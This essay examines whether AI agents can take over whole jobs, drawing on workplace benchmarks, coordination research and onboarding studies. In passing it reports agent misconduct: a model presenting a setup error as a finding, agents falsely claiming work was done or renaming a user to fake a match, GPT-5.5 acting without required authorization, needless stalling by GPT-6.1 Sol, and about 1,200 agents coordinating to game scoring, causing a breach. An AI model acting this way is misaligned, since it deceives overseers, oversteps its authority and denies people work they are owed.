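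Epoch AI then ran a larger test in October 2026, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarize in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

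Epoch AI scored the results of each task against a rubric, a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could acceptably leave the task to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They had more trouble inferring what was wanted from examples or judging what a result meant. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the written findings might not notice that this conclusion was false and came from a setup error.

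In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still put far too much information into its own. An Epoch AI designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch AI's work. None met the organization's standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

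Eleven tasks from one research organization are a small and unusual sample. The test was harder than an ordinary job in that the AI could not ask questions or fix a cluttered chart after a colleague's comments, as a new employee could. It was also easier in one way, because someone at Epoch AI had already decided what needed doing. The results are strong evidence that AI could not yet do all of these tasks alone, but they do not show how it would perform on the tasks of, for example, a benefits analyst.

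### Why 65 percent of a rubric is a rejected piece of work

Hong and colleagues write that, at Epoch AI, each piece of work that scored around 65 percent would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The requirements in a rubric apply together, so meeting most of them does not make up for missing the rest.

Suppose the benefits analyst's quarterly report has 20 requirements and an AI system meets 13. The seven it misses might include the correct total cost of the health plan. The head of human resources cannot use a report that meets only 65 percent of its requirements until someone finds and corrects the parts that are wrong, and starting again would sometimes be quicker.

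The 65 percent figure doesn't mean that AI is about two-thirds of the way to automating the task. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

An agent can answer a question correctly but omit something that matters more. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a tax test in which a client asks whether to sell an apartment in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it did not mention that the client would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A client who relied on that answer could have made the expensive mistake of selling too late.

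An average score can be much higher than the share of usable work. If a system meets each of 20 requirements 95 percent of the time, its average score is 95 percent, but if the errors are independent, it meets all 20 only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Real errors tend to occur together, which makes the share of error-free work higher. The gap is still large on Agents' Last Exam, where Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4 percent but passed only 45.9 percent of tasks.

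An employer can hand a task over to AI once AI reliably meets every requirement. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also leaves some of AI's progress out of the average score. Making a basic chart is only one step in a designer's work, and AI failed the harder task of designing a graphic in Epoch AI's style, which stayed in the test.

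### What a perfect score would leave open

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and RLI would not show that AI could take over whole professions. In these tests, the agent gets all its instructions in a single message and hands in one finished product. It doesn't have to find out what a client wants over several conversations, or revise a plan after the client has seen a draft. The tasks also leave out any particular company's policies, processes and strategy, and removing private information may have made the files simpler than real ones.

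Perfect scores on these tests would support the premise that AI can do each listed task, but not that it can do them together inside a firm over months.

Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs more than replace them, as coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. OpenAI drew a similar distinction when it released GDPval. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* quotes the company's view that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks that can be written down", but notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said otherwise. OpenAI's point about the test is valid even though the company sells AI and has reason to reassure workers.

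Because of the same distinction, someone can be deeply impressed by AI and still doubt that it can hold most jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He says this definition excludes most jobs because using a computer is only one part of them. The exclusion applies less to remote jobs, where nearly all the work passes through a computer, though much of that work still involves other people.

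Brand and Burnham point to a gap in the evidence. An agent with perfect scores might still succeed in a job, and researchers would need other tests to find out. Epoch AI's test partly addresses this by making models gather context for themselves, and other researchers have built simulated workplaces that include colleagues.

### The case that the gap will be short-lived

The opposing view is that these failures will soon be out of date. RLI's top score rose more than sixfold in under eight months. Epoch AI has already handed part of its charting to AI, and Hong and colleagues expect AI to reach the human standard on more tasks as it improves. AI failed all of Ho's tasks, but Ho forecast that it would no longer fail them by the end of the decade.

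The way employers judge work could also make the change look sudden. An AI system whose average score rises from 65 to 90 percent may still produce work that needs correcting every time, so an employer would see little benefit. A further improvement might bring many tasks up to the employer's standard at about the same time. On this view, the small economic effect of AI so far is poor evidence that the effect will stay small.

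It is much harder to say when the gap on this benchmark might close. If RLI's top score multiplied by six again in the next eight months, it would approach 100 percent in early 2027. If it kept rising by about 13 percentage points every eight months, it would get there in about 2030. These calculations aren't forecasts, because they rest on two scores from different test conditions, and the remaining projects may be harder than the ones AI can already do.

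Epoch AI's November result is weak evidence against this reading, since it came less than a month after the October one. A better objection is that rapid progress on assignments is evidence about whole jobs only if AI gets better at finding and defining work about as fast as it gets better at completing it. That may happen, since both draw on general abilities and developers can train for both. But in Epoch AI's tests, the leading models did worst on the tasks that required the most judgment, and even those tasks came with an assignment.

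## Coordination work that task lists leave out

The first premise in the argument for replacing an employee is that the task list covers the employee's work. A good reason to doubt this is that task lists leave out coordination work, which includes finding out what people need, getting information and approvals, handing work over and settling conflicts. Two examples are the benefits analyst's search for the changed payroll code and Thursday's call about the cost models.

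### A simple sum with inputs that are hard to get

In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical from organizational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for someone who already has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty arises when success depends on other people or other work, so the worker has to find the inputs, reconcile them or get them from someone else. Either can be high while the other is low. An engineer with a complete specification may face a very hard problem but need nobody's help. A nurse can easily give a routine dose, but only after a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it.

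The main example is a human resources employee who has to determine service dates after a merger. A service date is the date from which an employer counts someone's years of service. The answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential. The employee also has a deadline, so it matters whom they ask first.

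Suppose the benefits analyst's firm buys a company with 30 employees. Under the retirement plan, employees gain full rights to the firm's contributions after three years of service. One of the new employees joined the acquired company in March 2023, left for six months and then came back. If earlier service counts and the break does not, it takes a few seconds to work out that this person qualifies in September 2026.

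Finding out whether earlier service counts takes much longer. Under the handbook, service starts on the day someone joins the firm, but the merger agreement credits earlier years. The agreement is confidential, so the analyst needs permission to read the relevant clause. The benefits administrator has only the second hiring date, and the consultant with the older records takes three days to reply.

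On the analyst's task list, all this would probably come under "enter enrollments and changes when people join". An AI system could do that item perfectly if it were given the right dates, but this would be weak evidence that it could have found them itself.

### Six sources of organizational difficulty

Barres and colleagues draw on decades of research on organizations to identify six conditions that can make a task harder. The analyst could meet all of them in the same week:

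| Condition | How it makes work harder | Example after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | The task needs other people's work, or they need its result | Payroll needs the service dates to calculate contributions, and the analyst needs payroll's records to find the dates |
| Distributed information | Different people and systems hold the facts, which may conflict | The handbook and the merger agreement lead to different dates |
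| Authority | Someone else has the right to decide or approve | Only the head of human resources can decide which document applies |
| Timing | Steps have to happen in a certain order or by a certain time | The pay run is on Friday, so the analyst has to write to the slow consultant first |
| Conflicting interests | The people involved want different outcomes | Later dates save the firm money, while earlier dates benefit employees |
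| Changing conditions | The facts or goals change during the work | On Thursday, the lawyers extend the agreement to part-time staff |

The difficulty of coordination comes from how people and their work depend on each other, not from the number of people alone. If 30 employees each fill in a separate form, the analyst has more forms to collect, but no form depends on another.

*WorkWorlds* (2026) tested agents in a pharmaceutical company reconstructed from a real firm's records. The agents met 76.7 percent of the grading criteria when experts had picked out the files for each task, and 68.0 percent when the agents had access to everything the employee could see.

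Task lists also leave out the timing of tasks and how they depend on each other. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes a test in which agents handled many connected tasks at once and had to keep checking whether earlier work was finished. As the number of tasks rose from 12 to 46, the share that agents completed fell from 16.7 to 8.7 percent. These agents did badly even with 12 tasks, so newer ones might do much better with both loads.

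An agent can fail by doing something it is able but not authorized to do. Surge AI tested whether agents follow a company's standing instructions. In one case, GPT-5.5 was handling an employee's departure and should have waited because it lacked the required written authorization. In all three trials, it went ahead, requesting the employee's final pay, ordering the IT department to cut off access and announcing the departure to colleagues. It would have received full marks if graded only on completed steps, even though in one trial it looked for the authorization, found none and continued anyway.

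### How often benchmarks include these conditions

Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks, drawn from two public indices, from papers highlighted by major conferences, and from those on which at least two leading AI companies had reported results. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each benchmark's paper and record which of the six conditions were, according to the paper, part of the benchmark's tasks, setting or grading.

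Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks, or 23 percent, claimed to include any of the six, and about half of those claimed just one. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which give an agent a self-contained assignment, claimed none. Work with colleagues was nearly absent, with only four benchmarks in which colleagues held information the agent needed. Authority appeared in 27, most often as a written policy for the agent to follow. The service-date problem would require more than a written policy, because someone has to decide which of two policies applies.

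Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which sells evaluation data and would benefit if AI developers decided they needed new kinds of tests. The count also relies on papers' descriptions of their benchmarks, which may leave out an approval step. Still, there is reason to expect few such tests, because it is harder to score every agent reliably and fairly when other people can change the situation while an agent is working.

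Benchmark developers have begun to include more of this work. They claimed at least one of the six conditions for only one of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026. Part of the increase comes from a change in which benchmarks the indices track.

### Tests with simulated colleagues

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company, along with internal websites, shared files and a chat program. A language model played the coworkers, each with a name, role and responsibilities. The assignments were clear, but agents sometimes had to ask a coworker for information.

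The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 percent of the tasks. Most models struggled with tasks that involved the chat program. They also did worse on administrative and financial tasks than on programming, although Xu and colleagues thought people would find the programming harder. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named another colleague, and the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Another agent could not find the person it had to question, so it renamed a different user to match that person's name.

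These models are now well out of date, but the warning that came with the results still applies. The tasks did not cover all the work in any occupation, so the scores alone are not enough to judge whether AI could fully automate a job.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a newer benchmark, helps separate the difficulty of getting information from the difficulty of using it. It placed agents in a simulated engineering organization with 26 colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments began with a brief handoff, and the agent had to gather the remaining requirements from colleagues and records before changing the software. The two leading models passed about 63 percent of the tests that checked whether their changes worked, but completed fewer than 8 percent of the assignments.

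Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93 percent of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64 percent of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often did not follow up.

Xuan then gave some agents all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but did not complete a larger share of the assignments. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem. An agent that had a requirement might still implement it incompletely or wrongly report that it was done. This result counts against the view that AI already does the technical work well enough and falls short only on coordination.

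### Finding out what needs doing

Unlike both of those tests, *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) did not give the agent an assignment. It simulated six months in an organization and gave the agent access to one employee's mail, chat, calendar, files and business systems on a particular day. The agent had to work out what the employee still needed to do and then do it. For example, an engineer might owe a manager a decision about which of three AI training runs to use, following a company rule about which runs can be compared.

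The benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench, contains 120 such tasks for 44 employees. An agent scores zero on any task it never finds. On the others, its score depends mainly on what it changed, such as whether its email reached the right people or whether it changed the right records and no others. Across 17 models, average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1.

The weakest models missed many of the tasks, while the strongest lost most of their points on tasks they had found. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest score, found 95 percent of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99 percent but scored only 0.54, largely because it stopped to ask a question or reported that it could not continue on 41 percent of the tasks it attempted.

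A good employee should sometimes stop to ask, and a test that gives little or no credit for asking may favor reckless agents. But many of these questions were unnecessary. GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material on every attempt at three tasks about a list of business risks, while Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks on all nine of its attempts at the same tasks.

Agents also took on work they should have left alone. Of 1,663 such mistakes, 60 percent involved a request that someone had already answered, and 28 percent involved a request addressed to a colleague. In a real office, such mistakes could result in an insurer getting a second reply or two people changing the same record.

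These results weaken the claim that AI cannot notice work that nobody has assigned to it. The strongest models noticed nearly all such work in AutoBuddy-Bench, but each task there began with a request somewhere in the employee's records. Nobody asked the benefits analyst to find out whether payroll had changed a code. The analyst had to infer from a wrong total that something needed checking.

### A full day in a simulated company

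*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) combines several of these demands in a nine-hour workday. It simulates 56 companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. The handbook consists of 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent handles routine duties while running a cross-department project, parts of which only colleagues can complete. New events arrive during the day, so it has to change its priorities without losing track of earlier work.

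An agent passes a day only if it meets every required responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4 percent. Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20 percent.

The leading score is impressive for a test this strict, and much closer to the position claim than a score on separate assignments. An employer would still have a lot of checking to do. If Fable 5.2 had a 69.6 percent chance of passing each day, independent of the other days, it would get through a five-day week without a failure about 16 percent of the time (0.696⁵ ≈ 0.16). Human employees also miss things, so a perfect week is too high a standard. An employer would want to know how serious the failures were and whether anyone would notice them in time, and a pass rate does not measure either.

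A pass rate also cannot show why an agent failed a day's work. The agent might have forgotten to follow up with a colleague or made an arithmetic mistake. In tests like these, the colleagues are also simulated, and Barres and colleagues note that researchers have not settled whether language models are adequate substitutes for real people. A real payroll manager may forget to reply, give a vague answer to avoid blame, or help only because the analyst once did them a favor.

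### How much of a job is coordination?

O\*NET's survey records how often benefits specialists email, telephone and meet people, but not how many hours they spend doing so. Even those hours would be only a rough measure of coordination, because an email may just deliver a finished report, and a specialist working alone may spend an hour searching old payroll records to find out what another team did.

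Employers seem to pay more for people who work well with others, which is indirect evidence that coordination work is valuable. Barres and colleagues cite studies that found substantial and rising returns to social skills in the labor market, and another that found these skills predicted a group's performance about as well as measured intelligence did. But social skills differ from knowing whose approval a decision needs, and an AI system might learn one without the other.

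### Adding coordination to the list

One objection is that task lists do include coordination. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that many O\*NET task descriptions mention activities such as coordinating the work of others. The firm could also add "Coordinate with payroll, finance and the insurers" to the analyst's list as an eleventh item. If AI could do that too, the list would seem complete.

As the objection says, people who write task lists do notice coordination. But coordination is really part of the other tasks, not an eleventh one. The analyst coordinates with payroll to reconcile an invoice, and with finance to model a plan's cost. Someone could test an AI system on the invoice with all the files supplied, then test it separately on writing a polite message to payroll. The system might pass both tests and still not realize that the mismatch on the invoice was a reason to write the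 message.

A better fix is to keep the ten tasks and test them under the conditions in which the analyst does them. The reconciliation test would then include a deadline and a changed code that the payroll team had not mentioned. AutoBuddy-Bench and ORGWorld show that researchers can build tests of roughly this kind. The first premise is therefore false of an ordinary task list, because good results on the listed tasks, with everything supplied, leave some of the work untested. This does not mean that AI cannot do the missing work or that researchers cannot measure it.

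### Would a firm staffed by AI need less coordination?

Another objection is that much coordination exists only because the workers are human. If one AI system handled both payroll and benefits, nobody would need to tell the analyst about a changed code. Copies of a model could read the same records and reply immediately, and they would have no departmental budget to defend. Barres and colleagues based their six conditions on theories of human organizations, and they accept that some of the assumptions, such as specialized knowledge and self-interest, might not hold for AI workers.

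AI agents can already coordinate in large numbers, though not always for purposes an employer would want. Barres and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to try to game their scoring. This led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Teams of agents also have coordination problems. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put teams of 3 to 20 agents with different roles into a game in which they had to share resources and plan together. The best model succeeded on 52.0 percent of the tasks. Teams failed because communication broke down, agents confused their roles, or they lost track of a shared plan. Most of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, so the leading models would probably do better.

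In the AI Village, a longer trial, 27 agents work eight hours a day on goals such as running online stores. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich (2026) observes the project from outside and considers it closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. The project is useful for studying how agents organize themselves, but it cannot show whether they need less coordination than people would.

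Some coordination would remain even if agents communicated perfectly. The finance director and the head of human resources disagree about the health plan because they have different priorities, which better messages would not change. The insurer is a separate company with its own interests. Faster work could also increase the need for coordination. Barres and colleagues expect that people and agents who depend on each other's output may have to adjust to changes more often.

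The objection also involves a larger change than replacing one employee. If the 400-person firm gives only the analyst's job to an AI system, the payroll team is still human and may still change a code without telling anyone. To avoid that, the firm would have to hand over payroll too, and perhaps part of finance, and redesign how the work fits together. An AI system might therefore be unable to do the analyst's job in the firm as it is now, yet be able to run most of a department built around it.

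## Onboarding and knowledge of the organization

If the 400-person firm gave the benefits analyst's position to an AI system and changed nothing else, the system might have a great deal of information about health insurance but, like any new hire, almost none about the firm. Premise 3 is that AI able to do each task when given the inputs can also do all the tasks together inside a firm. Whether this is true therefore depends partly on whether the system can learn what an employee learns during onboarding, the first weeks or months in a job.

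### What a newcomer has to learn

Suppose the analyst leaves and the firm hires an equally qualified successor. The successor first needs accounts on the payroll system and the insurers' websites, and then has to find out that the current premium rates are in a spreadsheet called "final2", not in the folder called "Rates". It takes longer to learn who makes which decisions. The head of human resources officially approves every exception, but the payroll manager settles the small ones. The handbook requires a paper form for a change of address, but nobody has used the form for years. The successor also has to learn the firm's standards for good work, perhaps when the finance director sends back a careful four-page report because it should have been one page.

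Some knowledge of an organization is written down where a newcomer would look, such as the approval rules in the handbook. Some is recorded where a newcomer would have to search for it. For example, the reason one insurer's invoice always runs a month behind may be in an old email thread between two people who have since left. The rest is unwritten, such as which rules people ignore, and a newcomer has to learn it by asking, watching or making mistakes.

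Unwritten knowledge of an organization is usually called "tacit knowledge", a term that covers two different cases. One is knowledge that people cannot put into words, which the philosopher Polanyi (1962) discusses in *Tacit Knowing*. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and may have a wrong theory of it. People recognize a friend at a glance, but any description they gave would fit millions of others. Polanyi thought professional judgment was similar. Medical students learn symptoms from textbooks, but the knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* has the best-known version of the idea: "we can know more than we can tell".

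Most of what the successor has to learn can be put into words. For example, anyone in payroll could explain in ten seconds that nobody uses the paper form, but they have never had a reason to write it down. According to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for a system that would spread this kind of knowledge, people sometimes conceal what they know, but more often they are too busy to explain it or have no occasion to. Remote-first workplaces can make this worse because they offer fewer of the informal conversations in which people used to pass on such knowledge.

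Even a firm that wrote everything down would have to keep updating it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) described "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is leaving half empty. Because this knowledge is scattered among many people and changes daily, Hayek argued that no central authority could plan an economy well and that decisions should be left to people on the spot. As evidence of its importance, Hayek noted how much people in any occupation still have to learn after their training. The argument applies only partly to a single firm, especially one whose staff work remotely, because much of what they know about current circumstances passes through systems that an AI agent could read.

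Workers believe they know a lot that their employers have not recorded. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, asked 1,039 full-time US workers whether they had expertise that was missing from their employer's documents and training materials. In areas such as client interaction and project management, more than 80 percent reported having some or a lot. In addition, 59 percent had work-related information in personal email or chat accounts, where an agent with access to every company system still wouldn't find it. These figures suggest that unwritten knowledge is common, but they are weaker evidence of how much it matters, because people may overestimate how hard they would be to replace.

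### How long people take, and what it costs

Employers pay for this learning each time they hire. Mühlemann and Pfeifer, in *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, found that hiring a skilled worker cost German firms more than eight weeks of wages on average, or €4,700. The figure covers recruitment and the adaptation period, when a new hire produces less. At the median US pay for benefits specialists, eight weeks of wages would be about $12,000. Hiring 1 percent more workers raised a firm's total hiring costs by 1.3 percent.

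DX's *AI cuts developer onboarding time in half* measures one part of onboarding, the time new engineers at six multinational companies took to make their tenth pull request (a proposed change to the shared code). Engineers who did not use AI took 91 days, and those who used it every day took 49. The time was still falling in DX's later analysis of 400 companies, *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI*.

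DX sells tools for measuring software teams, and engineers who choose to use AI every day might have been quicker even without it. A tenth pull request also comes well before full productivity. Still, qualified people also need time to reach full speed, as the 91 days illustrate. If AI did cause much of the improvement, it is already helping people with one part of onboarding, which is finding things out.

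### An experiment on buried knowledge

Hua and Lian's *WorkWorlds*, the pharmaceutical test in which agents did better with hand-picked files, was designed to measure how much agents benefit when someone finds the right material in advance. The researchers took a real firm's records and changed the details so that nothing matched a real product or person. An agent took one employee's place on a particular date, with that employee's permissions, which in some cases gave access to 775 files. Two experts with more than ten years in the industry wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history, such as auditing a change of supplier or assessing a product's shelf life.

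Agents did each task under two conditions. In one, they had access to everything the employee could see. In the other, they had only the files that one of the experts had selected for the task, typically nine. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted all eight tasks four times under each condition, for a total of 192 runs. The researchers scored the work on 72 criteria and checked the agents' records to see whether the agents had read the evidence each criterion required.

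| | Files selected by an expert | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Needed evidence read | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Criteria met when it had not | 22% | 23% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

Agents that found the evidence did about equally well under both conditions, so the extra files did not confuse them much. They lost points because they found the evidence less often. Suppose agents with access to everything had found the evidence 90.4 percent of the time, and had otherwise performed as they did. They would have met about 78 percent of the criteria:

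0.904 × 0.842 + 0.096 × 0.23 ≈ 0.78

This is slightly above the 76.7 percent they met with the selected files, so better searching alone would have closed the gap. The calculation assumes that agents would have used the evidence they missed as effectively as the evidence they found. That may be too optimistic if the hardest evidence to find was also the hardest to interpret.

Having experts select the files did not always help. On a task about defending a validation, the share of criteria agents met was 13 percentage points lower with the experts' files, even though agents read the listed evidence just as often. The experts had probably left out related records that helped explain that evidence. For another task, one expert's first selection omitted a file that all 14 criteria depended on. An employer who briefs an agent by hand can make the same mistake, since experienced people forget what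 a newcomer doesn't know.

The estimated difference of 8.7 points is imprecise because it comes from eight tasks at one company, and its 95 percent interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6. The models tested are also no longer the latest. The experiment left out unwritten knowledge, which is a more important limit for onboarding. Two reviewers checked that the employee's files contained enough evidence for every criterion, and the researchers filled the one gap they found. The agents could not ask colleagues anything, and nothing changed while they worked. The results therefore show that knowledge buried in files is a real but fairly modest obstacle in an industry with abundant documents, but not how an agent would perform when the answer isn't in anyone's files.

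### How firms give agents context

Firms can now supply an agent with organizational context in several ways. They can write an instruction file that the agent reads before it starts. A more elaborate version is a "skill", which, as Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, explain, packages instructions, examples and small programs for a recurring kind of work. Firms can also let the agent search company data, give it accounts in the chat and email systems, or let it keep notes from one session to the next. For the analyst's job, these methods would convey different things:

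| Method | What it could convey | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files and skills | How to reconcile an invoice and who approves exceptions | Whatever the writer forgot, and anything that has changed since |
| Search over company data | The old email that explains the late invoice | Anything the agent doesn't think to look for, or that no file contains |
| Chat and email accounts | Colleagues' answers, and announcements such as a new payroll code | Phone calls, private messages, and answers to questions the agent doesn't ask |
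| Persistent memory | The finance director's preference for one-page reports, once the agent has seen it | Anything from before the agent arrived, and lessons it recorded wrongly |

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) argues for skills partly on the ground that agents cannot resolve ambiguities through conversation. Agents with chat accounts now can, though in tests with simulated colleagues, agents often asked too few questions or failed to follow up. Skills are still useful for slow-changing knowledge that many agents need.

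*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers at Microsoft and several universities, combines all four methods in simulated organizations staffed by language models. One agent, a financial modeler, has 20 skill packages, a private workspace, and chat, email and calendar accounts. It can read only the shared files that its role permits, and managers do not automatically have access to their subordinates' files. Saved records track unfinished work, but the model is shown only some of them at each step. The default limits are eight commitments, five discussions, five unresolved decisions and ten colleagues. An agent can therefore have a fact in its memory but not be shown it when it is needed.

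### When an agent doesn't know what it is missing

Search fails in a less obvious way when nothing prompts the agent to look. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in software projects whose developers follow undocumented conventions. In one task, an agent had to set up a search engine for a project that wrapped every user's query in a standard template. The stored texts had to go through the same template for queries to match them properly, but no document mentioned this. The agent's code ran without errors but failed every test, and its reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a gap.

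An agent using the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 19.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Giving it the source code of everything that its own code depended on raised that rate by only about a fifth. Jiang and colleagues then let the agent practice. They removed the contents of existing functions, had the agent rewrite them, and showed it where its version behaved differently from the original. Their system saved the lessons and displayed each one whenever the agent opened the relevant code. The success rate rose to 32.1 percent. With GPT-5.5 it rose from 16.0 to 42.8 percent, but with Qwen3.6-Plus only from 26.0 to 27.5 percent.

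Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that agents can recover much of this knowledge by analyzing the source code alone, though the paper concludes that they cannot. When the system drew its lessons directly from the code, without practice, but still displayed them at the right moment, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 27.5 percent of tasks, achieving about two-thirds of the full improvement. Some of the knowledge that seemed unwritten was in the code but hard to find, and the agent needed reminders of it more than it needed practice.

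An AI system in the analyst's position could practice in a similar way by redoing two years of old reconciliations and comparing its results with the analyst's. It might learn that the analyst always moved one insurer's charges to the previous month, but it would be less likely to learn why, or when to stop doing so. Software also has tests that quickly show whether code works, while the firm may not learn for months that its agent has misunderstood a rule about retirement contributions. Even after practice, the agents in the experiment still failed most of their tasks.

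### Training on simulated organizations

Developers can also try to make models better at starting work in any unfamiliar organization. Wei and colleagues generate an organization from a short description and let its simulated staff send requests, hold meetings and review each other's work. In one run, a financial firm of 12 people went from 27 files to 497 over six simulated months. The researchers then turned requests from such organizations, along with the files available at the time, into 406 test tasks and a separate set of training material.

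Each test task comes with about 45 files, so an agent has to work out which ones matter. GPT-6 Astra met every required criterion on 74.4 percent of the tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the weakest of the three models in the pharmaceutical test, met them all on 33.5 percent. This large gap suggests that newer models would also lose less performance when they have to find their own files, although the test does not separate finding evidence from using it. GPT-6 Astra still missed at least one critical requirement on about a fifth of the tasks.

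Wei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the material. Its average score on 79 GDPval tasks rose from 65.8 to 73.7 percent, and its success rate on APEX-Agents rose from 9.4 to 19.4 percent. But the model learned partly by imitating stronger ones and was compared with itself before training, so imitating a stronger model on any kind of work might have produced some of the gain. The largest improvement was on a test of command-line work, which has little to do with organizations.

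This kind of training could teach a model habits that help in any firm, such as checking whether a newer version of a file exists, but not which of the 400-person firm's rules people ignore. A person who has worked for five other employers also has to learn this kind of thing at the sixth, although they will probably settle in faster there.

### A lasting barrier or a one-time cost

Some researchers think unwritten knowledge will remain a barrier to AI that works from the first day. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) takes a strong form of this view, arguing that most of what makes organizations effective is undocumented and that no improvement in a model's language ability will make up for failing to capture it. But its examples of where this knowledge is found include chat threads, voice notes, recorded calls and the margins of proposals, which are all records. An agent with permission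 to search them would need to find buried knowledge, and the pharmaceutical experiment suggests that agents do this fairly well.

The barrier is more convincing where people have reasons to withhold what they know. In a later version of their study, summarized in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, Cullen and colleagues offered 971 paid survey takers $10 for the right to use their past answers. Among those who had just learned that such data can train AI, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. Song and colleagues had 61 professionals complete a simulated work task and then decide whether their employer could reuse the knowledge they had shown. They were less willing to let an AI system use it than another professional. Those who did agree to AI reuse withheld their conversations with colleagues more often than their finished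 work, and a newcomer might learn from those conversations how the firm really operates.

Employers can try to record work instead of relying on employees to explain it. Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they're hoarding expertise* reports that Meta told thousands of US employees it would capture their clicks and keystrokes to train agents. The workers who were hoarding expertise said they feared that AI agents would replace them. A firm that trains an AI system on its staff's work may therefore make the knowledge it hasn't recorded harder to get.

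The opposing view is that a firm needs to onboard an AI system only once. A firm has to teach each human hire separately and loses what they learned when they leave, but it can copy what it has taught an AI system to every instance. Cullen and colleagues describe this as turning expertise, which firms have had to rent by employing people, into capital they can own and scale. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about practice, which takes extra computing but only once for each codebase.

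Defenders of this view also reply to Polanyi that others may still be able to learn what a person knows but cannot explain. Medical students learn to diagnose from cases and a teacher's corrections, and AI models also learn from examples. Cullen and colleagues describe customer service systems that developers train on recordings of a company's best agents, who might not be able to explain why their calls go well. This works best when there are many recorded examples with known outcomes, but some tasks come up rarely. A benefits analyst, for example, may handle a late form for a newborn once or twice a year.

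Copying an AI system saves more when more people do the same job in the same organization. Suppose teaching a system one company's way of handling benefits costs a hypothetical $200,000. A company that hires ten analysts a year, at a hiring cost of $12,000 each, would recover this from hiring costs alone in less than two years. The 400-person firm has one analyst. If it replaces that person every five years, it spends an average of $2,400 a year on hiring and would need more than 80 years to recover the cost this way. For the change to be worthwhile, the firm would need much cheaper onboarding or savings on the analyst's salary. A software vendor could spread the cost of general knowledge over many clients, but it would still have to learn each client's exceptions.

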